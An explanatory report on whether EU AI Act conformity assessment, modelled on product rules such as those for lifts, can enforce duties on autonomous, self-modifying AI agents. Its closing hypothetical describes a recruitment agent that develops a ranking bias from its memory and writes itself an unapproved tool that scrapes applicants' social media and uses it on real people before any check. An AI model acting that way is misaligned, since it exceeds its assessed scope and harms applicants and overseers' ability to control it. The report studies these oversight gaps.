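# Conformity assessment for autonomous AI: can duties before and after release be enforced?

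## What conformity assessment is and which duties it is meant to enforce

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets requirements specified in advance. In the European Union (EU), goods that can injure people, such as toys, medical devices, radio equipment and lifts, normally go through this procedure before they can be sold. The manufacturer collects evidence that the product meets the law, and an outside body examines that evidence if the risk is high enough. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, applies the procedure to AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of these systems now carry out long tasks with little human approval, and some change their behaviour after release. It is unclear whether a procedure designed for physical goods can hold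 the makers of such systems to their legal duties, and the answer may differ between duties.

### How the system works for a lift

An ordinary passenger lift goes through every stage, starting with the law. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Lifts Directive, lists essential health and safety requirements. Most of these specify a result but not how to engineer it. For instance, a device must keep the car from falling if the power fails or a part breaks. The device has to be independent of the ropes and stop a fully loaded car at the highest speed the installer expects, without a jolt that hurts the people inside. The lift must not be able to start while the device is out of order.

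The directive gives no figure for a harmful jolt. Such figures belong in harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The European Commission's *Lifts* page stresses that their use is voluntary. If the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, an installer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the lift meets the requirements the standard covers. An installer may use another solution but must show directly that it satisfies the law.

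On one of the routes open to installers, a notified body (an organisation, often private, that a member state has designated for this work) examines a model lift. It studies the technical documentation (drawings, calculations, test reports and risk analysis) and inspects a specimen that can serve at least three floors. If the lift meets the requirements, the notified body certifies the type. Each lift built to that type can then have a final inspection in its own building, where the notified body runs it empty and fully loaded, checks that the safety devices still work when the power fails, and loads the car to 1.25 times its rated load to look for distortion. The installer signs a declaration of conformity, fixes the CE mark inside the car with the notified body's number beside it, and keeps the declaration and the inspection certificate for ten years. The CE mark is the installer's own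 statement that the lift complies and is not awarded by a public authority.

Afterwards, each member state's market surveillance authorities may evaluate any lift they have good reason to think dangerous. They can demand repairs, and if the installer does nothing, they can forbid the lift's use or recall it. They can also act against a lift that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Incomplete technical documentation is an infringement even if nothing is wrong with the lift.

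National law covers routine maintenance of lifts, but a substantially modified lift is again subject to the directive. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), which summarises the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules, the test for whether a modified product counts as "new" first considers whether its original performance, purpose or type has changed.

### The modules, and who checks the assessors

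The EU's rules for lifts follow the New Legislative Framework, a pair of EU acts from 2008 that serve as a common pattern for product laws. One of the two, the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), sets out eight assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, some of which have variants. Lawmakers choose from these modules for each product according to how dangerous it is.

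Module A is self-assessment. The manufacturer writes the technical documentation, controls its own production and declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. Two variants add supervised tests, one on every unit and the other on samples at random intervals. But the manufacturer may have an accredited in-house body carry out these tests.

Module B is type examination, the procedure that the model lift went through. The notified body may examine a complete specimen, the documents together with specimens of critical parts, or the documents alone. Where a product law permits the last option, an assessor can certify a design without running the product. A type certificate covers only the design, so checks on production have to follow. Under Modules C to F, depending on the module, the manufacturer or a notified body tests finished units or samples against the approved type, or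 the notified body audits the manufacturer's own testing procedures. Under Module G, which is for one-off products, the notified body verifies the finished unit.

Under Module H, full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the firm's quality management system rather than the product. It approves and then audits the firm's written procedures for design, manufacture and testing, on the assumption that a sound system will produce compliant products. Under a variant called H1, it also examines the design.

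The European Commission regards all these routes as leading to the same level of conformity, but they do not produce the same evidence. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Modules B, C, F and G involve no compulsory audit of the quality management system. This may matter little for a lift, because an assessor can test the finished product. But much of an AI system's safety depends on how its maker watches for faults after release, when it retrains the system and who has to approve an update. An assessor cannot check these practices by examining a specimen of the system.

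Assessors must also show that they are competent. That article, written by four employees of the German Accreditation Body, describes how this works. Each member state has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which examines would-be assessors against international standards. There are separate standards for inspection bodies, laboratories, auditors of management systems and certifiers of products. The state then notifies the Commission of the successful candidates, which are therefore called "notified bodies". Accreditation is the preferred proof of competence but is not compulsory. A state may evaluate a candidate itself if it sends its evidence to the Commission and the other states. For the AI Act's own third-party procedure, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends the standard for product certifiers, because the assessor has to study technical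 documentation as well as a management system.

An assessor must be independent as well as competent. The European Union's lifts directive bars a notified body from designing, installing or maintaining the lifts it assesses, and from selling advice that would compromise its judgement. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments they do or on the results. Yet the installer chooses the notified body. The directive gives some protection against shopping around for a lenient one. An applicant must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, an installer whose lift fails the final inspection must return to the same body, and notified bodies tell each other about refusals. Scholars have nonetheless criticised the AI Act for leaving assessment to private bodies that have contracts with the firms they assess, as Jacobs and colleagues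 record.

### The AI Act's risk tiers and dates

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so most AI systems never need one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four tiers of risk. The first consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are the second tier. Systems in the third have transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, and the Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated.

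A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III to the Act lists uses, including screening job applicants, scoring exams and checking credit. A system for a listed use is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. Annex I lists product laws, such as the Lifts Directive. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of that product. An example would be AI that controls a lift's protection against falling. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment.

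The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

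The recitals to the Omnibus give late standards and late national authorities as the reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

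The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates, or to later units of the same type and model, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. What counts as an unchanged design is fairly clear for a lift, but much less clear for software that rewrites parts of itself.

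### Agents, and products that change in use

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with external tools and little human approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five traits of agents. An agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and uses outside tools such as databases, browsers and code interpreters. It takes intermediate steps without asking a person each time, changes things outside itself by sending emails or moving money, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

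Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk because of its use, not merely because it has these traits. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection letters is subject to all the high-risk duties. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds is subject mostly to transparency duties under the Act, even though, as Nannini and colleagues observe, the two probably share an internal pattern of a language model calling tools. When they wrote in April 2026, the word "agent" did not appear in the Act. In July the European Union added "Agentic AI", without defining it, under emerging technologies in the codes that specify which kinds of system a notified body may assess.

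Many agents are also self-modifying systems, whose behaviour changes in use through learning, stored memory or edits to their own code or tools. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for this, since it mentions adaptiveness after deployment. The assessment procedures are harder to apply to such systems. In type examination, the notified body tests a specimen, and the result is taken to hold for later units because they match it. For lifts, the European Union requires the technical documentation to list every permitted variation between the model and the lifts derived from it, with maximum and minimum values. The installer must tell the notified body about any change outside that list that may affect conformity, and the body decides whether the certificate still holds.

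Conformity assessment works less well for an agent with a memory. Two copies that are identical at release will come to differ as they handle different work, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other, and about the same copy six months later. The duty to report a change also assumes that someone decided to make it. If the change builds up while the system is running, nobody may know there is anything to report.

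Ordinary products also change with use. A lift's ropes wear and its brakes lose their grip, and inspectors have long dealt with this. But worn lifts fail in ways that engineers already understand, and an inspector can repeat the original load test and compare the results. An agent that has changed may behave in ways that nobody wrote a test for.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. This is an interpretation of the legal text, not a finding about any particular product, and it depends heavily on the drift being untraceable. A provider who logs the drift and keeps it within limits is in a better position to comply, especially if an assessor approved those limits in advance.

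The EU's Machinery Regulation sets a precedent for treating such products separately. Jacobs and colleagues explain that it requires a third-party assessment for any type of machine whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. The Omnibus has since removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

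### Three families of duty

The Act's duties on high-risk systems are easier to judge in three groups: design, documentation and shutdown.

Design duties concern the system itself. The provider must manage its risks, use suitable data, make it accurate, robust and secure, and build it so that people can oversee it. These duties apply before release, when the system is assessed, but the system must keep meeting them for as long as it is in use. An assessment made before release may be a much weaker guide to how an agent will behave in use than to how a lift will.

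Documentation duties apply both before and after release. Before release, the provider must compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities and notified bodies assess it. The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized firms, and those somewhat larger, to use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. After release, the duties cover the logs that the system generates and post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to collect and review evidence of how the system performs. Documentation duties are the easiest of the three groups to enforce, because an authority can readily check whether a file exists. The formal infringements listed in the European Union's 2008 Decision all concern marks, declarations and documents. An authority short of engineers will be tempted to focus on such infringements, even though a product with a complete file can still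 be dangerous.

The duties in the shutdown group begin before release, when the provider must build in a stop function that lets a person halt the running system in a safe state. After release, someone has to decide to use it. This may be the deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority in professional work) or the provider, which must correct or withdraw a system that turns out not to comply. An authority may also order the system stopped.

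Stopping immediately does not always leave a system in a "safe state". The Lifts Directive requires an overheating lift to finish the movement in progress and then refuse new commands, because a car stuck between floors is a hazard too. Interrupting an agent halfway through a batch of payments or database edits poses a similar problem, and no safety standard yet defines where the agent can safely stop. The traditional remedies of recall and withdrawal also don't describe stopping a program that is already running. In the 2008 Decision, "recall" means getting a product back from its user, and "withdrawal" means keeping it from reaching one.

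### When a duty is enforceable

Whether conformity assessment can enforce a given duty depends on five conditions. They are a working test based on what has to go right for the rules on lifts to have any effect, and no statute lists them.

1. It is clear from the duty what must be true of the system or the provider.
2. Someone can observe whether it is true.
3. That observer has access to what they need to see, and a reason to report it honestly.
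4. Later changes bring the system back for checking.
5. An order or a penalty takes effect on whoever has broken the duty.

A duty that fails one of these may still be worth having, because honest firms follow rules that nobody checks, and the maker of a non-compliant product can be held liable for the damage it causes. But the certificate then adds little, since firms are complying out of honesty or fear of liability.

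The duty to fit a lift with a device that stops the car from falling does well on all five conditions. It specifies the load and the speed, tests with a full car and the power off show whether the device works, and the notified body can inspect the lift. Design changes go back to that body, and the authorities can take the lift out of use. The duty is weakest on the third condition, because the installer chooses the assessor.

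AI systems have difficulty meeting the first condition. The 2008 Decision calls for essential requirements precise enough to assess even where no harmonised standard exists. Only one AI standard has been published, so a provider who wants to know today how much robustness or human oversight is enough has no harmonised standard to consult, and it is doubtful whether the wording of the Act alone can settle the matter. If a system drifts untraceably, the second and fourth conditions both fail, because nobody will send it back to its assessor over a change they cannot see. Self-assessment makes the third condition harder to meet, because the firm is then observing itself.

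The fifth condition depends on where the software runs. A provider that hosts an agent on its own servers can halt every copy within minutes, whereas recalling a lift requires a visit to each building. If customers run downloaded copies on their own machines, an order to the provider does not stop those copies.

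## Legal analysis of the duties before release

A duty can be enforced only if someone can tell what it requires, so the wording of the AI Act should be examined before any evidence about how well assessments work. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for a high-risk system, and Article 17 requires its provider to run a quality management system. The provider collects evidence of compliance in technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. Article 43 determines who examines that evidence, which for most high-risk agents is the provider itself.

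### Reading, testing and judging

The Act does not specify how to check each requirement. An assessor can read the file, test the system or make a judgment, and most articles require more than one of these.

| Provision | What reading can establish | What testing can establish | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | A documented process, a list of risks, test thresholds set in advance | Whether the system meets those thresholds | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
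| Article 10, data | Where the data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them | Error rates and the share of each group in the data | Whether the data represent the people affected well enough |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Whether all nine parts are there and up to date | Whether the system matches its description | Whether the file demonstrates compliance |
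| Article 12, logs | Which events the provider says the system records | Whether it records them | Which events are relevant to risk |
| Article 13, instructions for deployers | Whether the required contents are there | Whether the stated accuracy holds up | Whether a deployer can interpret the output |
| Article 14, human oversight | Which oversight measures the provider has built in | Whether the stop function halts the system | Whether a person can oversee it effectively |
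| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Which metrics the provider has declared | Scores on test data and resistance to known attacks | Which level is appropriate |
| Article 17, quality management | Written procedures on thirteen subjects | Whether records and staff practice match the procedures | Whether the procedures are adequate |

Reading the documents is the method that takes the least work. The nine parts of Annex IV include the system's purpose and versions, its design choices, its training data, its risk management, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also describe any changes to the system it has already planned. An assessor can check all this against a list and will easily notice a missing report. The procedures under Article 17 are just as easy to list, but a file shows only that a procedure exists. To learn whether staff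 follow it, an auditor has to interview them and look at their records.

A provider may be unable to complete the file alone, because many firms build agents on another company's model and cannot describe training data they have never seen. The EU's Omnibus requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

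Testing works best for the logging duty in Article 12 and for the stop function. An assessor can run an agent through a set of tasks and compare the log with what the agent did. Accuracy is harder to test because the assessor needs cases with known right answers. Article 9 requires the provider to test before release against metrics and thresholds it has already defined, so the provider cannot set the pass mark after seeing the score, though it still chooses the mark. For systems that continue learning after release, Article 15 requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An assessor can examine those measures before release, but the loops develop only once the system is in use.

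Assessing whether an agent meets these duties requires judgment. Suppose a firm sells an agent that ranks job applicants. An assessor can read where the training CVs came from and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the agent ranks one group of names slightly lower, somebody has to decide whether it complies. Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify who decides. None of these articles sets a numerical threshold, so two competent assessors could see the same gap in rankings and reach opposite conclusions.

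Many of these judgments also depend on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider can therefore make some requirements easier to meet by describing a narrower purpose. The duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including interaction with other AI systems, only partly limits this tactic. An agent sold for general office work, by contrast, has a purpose too broad for any test to cover fully.

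### Internal control, the usual route for agents

Annex VI sets out a three-step procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. The provider then signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, for most uses, registers the system in an EU database. It need not show the documentation to outsiders unless an authority asks for it. Annex VI does not require new tests, because the provider relies on those it ran during development.

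Internal control is compulsory for all the areas in Annex III except biometrics: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent's autonomy and its ability to change in use do not affect its assessment route. A hiring agent that rewrites its own tools goes through the same three steps as a fixed scoring formula, if both count as high-risk AI systems.

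According to a recital to the Act, lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different. Article 43 lets the Commission extend such assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

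The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. If it concludes that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, it must document its reasons before release and register the system. The Omnibus removed two items from the information the provider must register, but authorities can still request the full reasoning. This exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, so most agents that rank applicants do not qualify.

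Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system and of post-market monitoring. It has no equivalent of the repeated audits that notified bodies carry out. This weakness is especially serious for an agent that changes in use, because the firm's procedures may be the only thing that would catch the change.

### What a notified body may examine

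The third-party procedure in Annex VII is much more demanding. The provider applies to a notified body with its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs it. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

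The notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, and only after all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. An assessor of an agent would therefore have to rely mainly on documents and the agent's behaviour. If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. If the system passes, the provider receives a certificate. The notified body then audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

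Within Annex III, only biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) are subject to assessment by a notified body. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Neither yet covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a provider undergoing assessment now would need a notified body. Once harmonised standards cover these requirements, the requirements will be clearer and more providers will be able to assess themselves. Separate rules apply to police, immigration and asylum authorities.

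The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or by a firm in the same group. The Office has the same responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1e), it is also responsible for assessing these systems before release if they are high-risk and need a third-party assessment. Notified bodies carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs badly.

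The AI Office is likely to assess few systems before release. Among systems built on the developer's own model, the European Union excluded those related to Annex I products, and within Annex III only biometric systems ever need third-party assessment. If a large AI developer sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but the developer would still carry out the assessment before release. If the same firm sold an emotion-recognition system, the AI Office would carry out the assessment.

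In ordinary third-party assessment, the provider chooses its assessor. Under this arrangement, it applies to the Commission, which assigns the notified body, so the provider cannot shop around for a lenient one. The provider still pays that body directly.

### The product route and its gaps

Article 43(3) applies to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The provider uses the assessment procedure in that product's law, and the assessment must also cover the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Jacobs and colleagues compiled a table showing which assessment procedures a provider could use for each product category, alone or in combination with others. It covers the AI Act and the product laws in Section A of Annex I.

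Every module in the EU's 2008 framework is available for some product. Annex VII closely resembles Module H1, which combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the design. Only the laws on lifts and cableways offer H1, and other laws often let the provider choose a route without such an audit. For example, a radio manufacturer that has not applied harmonised standards can control production itself after a notified body has examined the type.

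Jacobs and colleagues consider the missing audit a serious defect. They argue that a single inspection of a continuously learning or opaque system is inconclusive, and that only repeated checks can show whether the firm follows its own procedures. Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters chose modules with physical production faults in mind. Such modules may not detect a system that becomes more biased as people use it.

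Jacobs and colleagues found a different problem with custom-made medical devices. EU medical device law exempts most of these from third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. One example is made-to-order diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. Since no third party has to assess the device, the AI in it does not count as high-risk, and the provider does not have to comply with Articles 9 to 15 or Article 17. The researchers think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus does not contain.

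A similar question arises with toys and some boats, whose makers can avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. On a strict reading, AI in these products would not be high-risk under the Act, because third-party assessment is not always required. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading, since it would leave part of Article 43(3) with nothing to regulate. The final Omnibus supports their view, because it describes high-risk products whose makers may still rely on standards instead of a notified body. Makers can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Articles 9 to 15, which is impossible until those documents exist.

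The Omnibus also changed the audit rule, but not in the way Jacobs and colleagues feared. The original Article 43(3) required an examination of the AI system's documentation, with further tests if necessary, but no audit of the quality management system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal added the audit but deleted the sentence requiring the examination. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only replace a missing audit with a missing examination. Under Module H, where the notified body approves the firm's procedures, the body could have certified an AI system without examining the system at all.

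The article appeared on 17 July 2026, nine days after Parliament and Council had adopted a different text. The adopted Article 43(3) applies the parts of Annex VII on assessing and then monitoring the quality management system, and keeps those on examining documentation, running tests and gaining access to the model. This meets the objection wherever a notified body is involved. The main exception is the route based on harmonised standards, which will not involve a notified body once it becomes available.

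The authors' employer accredits the organisations that would carry out additional audits, so their preference for more auditing deserves some caution. Anyone can check the gaps they identify against the legal texts. But their claim that an audit makes an assessment conclusive is about how firms behave, and a table of procedures cannot confirm it.

The Commission may still reduce the duties on this route. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the matching AI Act duties. Overall protection must not fall, but assessors could have less to check.

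### Machines that change themselves

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety functions that show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Makers of some other hazardous machines can apply harmonised standards and do the assessment themselves. According to the table by Jacobs and colleagues, the maker of a self-evolving machine does not have this option and must choose type examination followed by its own production control, verification of the individual unit, or full quality assurance.

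This is the closest EU product law comes to a rule for self-modifying systems, but it arguably doesn't cover a model that learned everything before release and then stays fixed. It is unclear whether an agent counts as self-evolving if its model is fixed but its stored memory keeps growing. Jacobs and colleagues mention similar arrangements for medical devices, but found nothing comparable in most of the other product laws.

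The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Article 43(3) does not apply. The third-party rule for self-evolving machines still applies, because the Omnibus did not amend that part of the Machinery Regulation. But the new compulsory audit of the quality management system no longer covers machinery. The rules the Commission must add to machinery law include those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 43. A maker of a self-evolving machine will therefore have to run a quality management system, but if it chooses type examination, no notified body has to audit that system.

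### Standards and assessors at the end of 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to replace some of the judgment with measurable criteria. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it has to review a standard before the standard can create a presumption of conformity.

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, had passed that review by October 2026. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as part of a wider set of standards and applicable to every sector.

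*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, found that a draft standard from October 2025 turned Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can implement and audit. The draft thus makes the easiest duties to check even easier to check, but leaves those that depend most on judgment as vague as before.

The people who write the remaining standards will make many of the decisions that lawmakers left open. Jacobs and colleagues note disputes over whether requirements about fundamental rights can be turned into technical ones at all, and whether the standard-setting process is open and democratic enough. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the second issue on 27 November 2026, when she called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency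 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The designation of notified bodies is also behind schedule. A state needs a national authority before it can designate any, and the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were late in naming theirs one week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, published in the trade publication Medtech Insight, describes delays in designating the bodies that can review AI-enabled medical devices and attributes them partly to states that have been slow to appoint the responsible authorities.

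The Omnibus temporarily allows a body already notified under a product law to assess the AI in products covered by that law, if its original approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties on AI in products begin to apply. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body can continue its assessments while it waits for a decision. The Omnibus has no such arrangement for biometric systems, whose providers will need newly designated bodies by December 2027.

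Notified bodies' competence to test agents is a further difficulty. Among the codes used to designate these bodies, one covers agentic AI together with any other emerging technology not covered elsewhere, and another covers systems based on general-purpose models. An agent built on a language model could plausibly fall under either. A state that designates a body for "emerging" technologies in general may therefore learn little about whether it can test an agent.

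Legal analysis can establish who must check what, and with what access, but not whether the checks find anything. Under the Act, a notified body must run its own tests if it distrusts the provider's, but those tests may still miss an agent's faults. Under Annex VI, a provider examines its own file, but the text does not show how often providers then decide not to release the product.

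## Legal analysis of changes, monitoring and shutdown after release

A conformity assessment made before release stays valid until the system undergoes a "substantial modification", so the AI Act's control over an agent that changes in use depends largely on how the Act defines that term. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that occurs after release, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

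If all three hold, the system needs a new conformity assessment. According to *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a web edition of the amended article, this applies even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. Nannini and colleagues set out the narrower test for software in the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. A software change creates a new product only if it alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues find it unclear whether an agent that changes while running ever meets the last condition, since nobody supplies it again. Article 43(4) settles that point for high-risk AI. It does not answer their broader objection that the drafters of product law had firmware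 updates in mind, and that there is no obvious moment to reassess an agent that changes a little every day.

It is also unclear how much evidence the test requires. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance. But Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) quotes a recital under which a system counts as new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for instance a change of operating system or software architecture. A provider who follows the recital has to reassess the system on suspicion of an effect on compliance, rather than waiting for signs of one as the article allows. The article takes precedence, though courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think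 tank CERRE.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release. The provider must have determined the change, including its effect on performance, by the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation, together with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

This exemption seems redundant, because the definition already excludes every change the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. Courts usually avoid readings that make a provision redundant, so they might conclude that only learning systems benefit from advance planning and that a provider who plans to replace a component must still reassess the system. They might instead treat the exemption as clarifying what "foreseen or planned" means for a learning system. That seems more likely, because the definition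 is worded generally, but it would oddly require a detailed description of changes through learning, while a looser kind of foresight might be enough for other changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the same idea much further for medical devices. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

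- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It states whether each will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get it or only those at certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
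- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to market the device, and authorises the two together. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. For example, the manufacturer of a hospital monitor that warns nurses when a patient is becoming unstable could plan to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches as many real emergencies. The manufacturer could not use that plan to start selling the monitor as a predictor of emergencies an hour ahead. The plan doesn't cover new intended uses, unlisted changes or updates that fail its acceptance criteria. Updates that fail the criteria should not be released. The other changes need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.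 Changing the plan itself generally also needs the FDA's agreement.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, nobody outside the provider approves the plan for most Annex III systems, because the provider does the assessment itself. A provider could write a very broad list of permitted changes, and an authority might not see it until something had gone wrong. Where a notified body has certified the system, the provider must tell that body about intended changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. The FDA's approach is also a limited model for agents, because in its guidance the agency expects a modest number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test one by one, and no such list exists for an agent that can write its own tools.

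### A recruitment agent that changes three times

Suppose a firm sells an agent that ranks job applicants. The firm carries out the conformity assessment itself and releases the agent in early 2028, after the high-risk duties begin to apply. An employer uses the agent for a year. In that time, the agent builds up a memory, writes itself a tool and receives a new underlying model.

The first change is in the agent's memory. The agent keeps notes on which candidates the recruiters liked, and after six months it ranks graduates of a few universities higher than it used to. The model is the same, but the Act regulates the whole system, and the memory helps determine the system's output. A provider could argue that only the data have changed, but the argument would be weak. Whether the provider foresaw the change is less clear, because it knew that the memory would grow but may not have predicted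 the new preference. Article 43(4) refers to changes in "performance" as well as in the system, which suggests that a sentence in the file about growing memory is not enough. If the new preference puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage, it probably affects compliance with the rules on feedback loops and accuracy, and the agent needs a new assessment. The agent probably doesn't need one if the rankings have changed but remain as accurate and fair as the provider declared.

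Next, the agent writes a script that searches applicants' social media accounts and scores what it finds. This is clearly a change, and the definition does not require a human to have made it. Nannini and colleagues regard choosing from a documented catalogue of tools as planned behaviour, but this script was not in a catalogue. The provider might point to a line in its documentation saying that the agent "may create tools as needed", but such a general line fits poorly with the requirement for a detailed description. The intended purpose is still to rank applicants, but the new source of data raises risks that the provider never assessed, so a new assessment is very likely necessary. A script that only converts PDF files to plain text would probably not need one.

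The provider cannot avoid this by calling the script a separate, harmless program. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. However, responsibility may shift to the employer if it asked for the script, because a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that a company may also become the provider of a high-risk system if its recruiters build their own agent in Copilot Studio to score and shortlist candidates.

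The agent will also have used the script on real applicants before anyone can assess it. A provider can prevent this by requiring approval for each new tool before the agent runs it, but the agent then loses some of the autonomy that the provider is selling.

Finally, the firm replaces the underlying model with its supplier's latest version. If a new operating system can make a system legally new, a new model surely can. The provider may have planned to upgrade every year, but in 2028 it could not describe the performance of a model that didn't exist yet. It could have set tests and pass marks in advance for any replacement, as the FDA's protocol does. Whether that would make the change "foreseen or planned" is the least certain point in the example. The exemption in Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn, so it doesn't help when the provider replaces the model. Suppliers also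 update hosted models without changing their names, so the provider may not know there is a change to assess.

The three changes may also interact. The new model could read the old notes differently and use the script more often. The Act has no rule for adding up changes that are each too small to count, whereas the FDA asks manufacturers to assess their combined effect.

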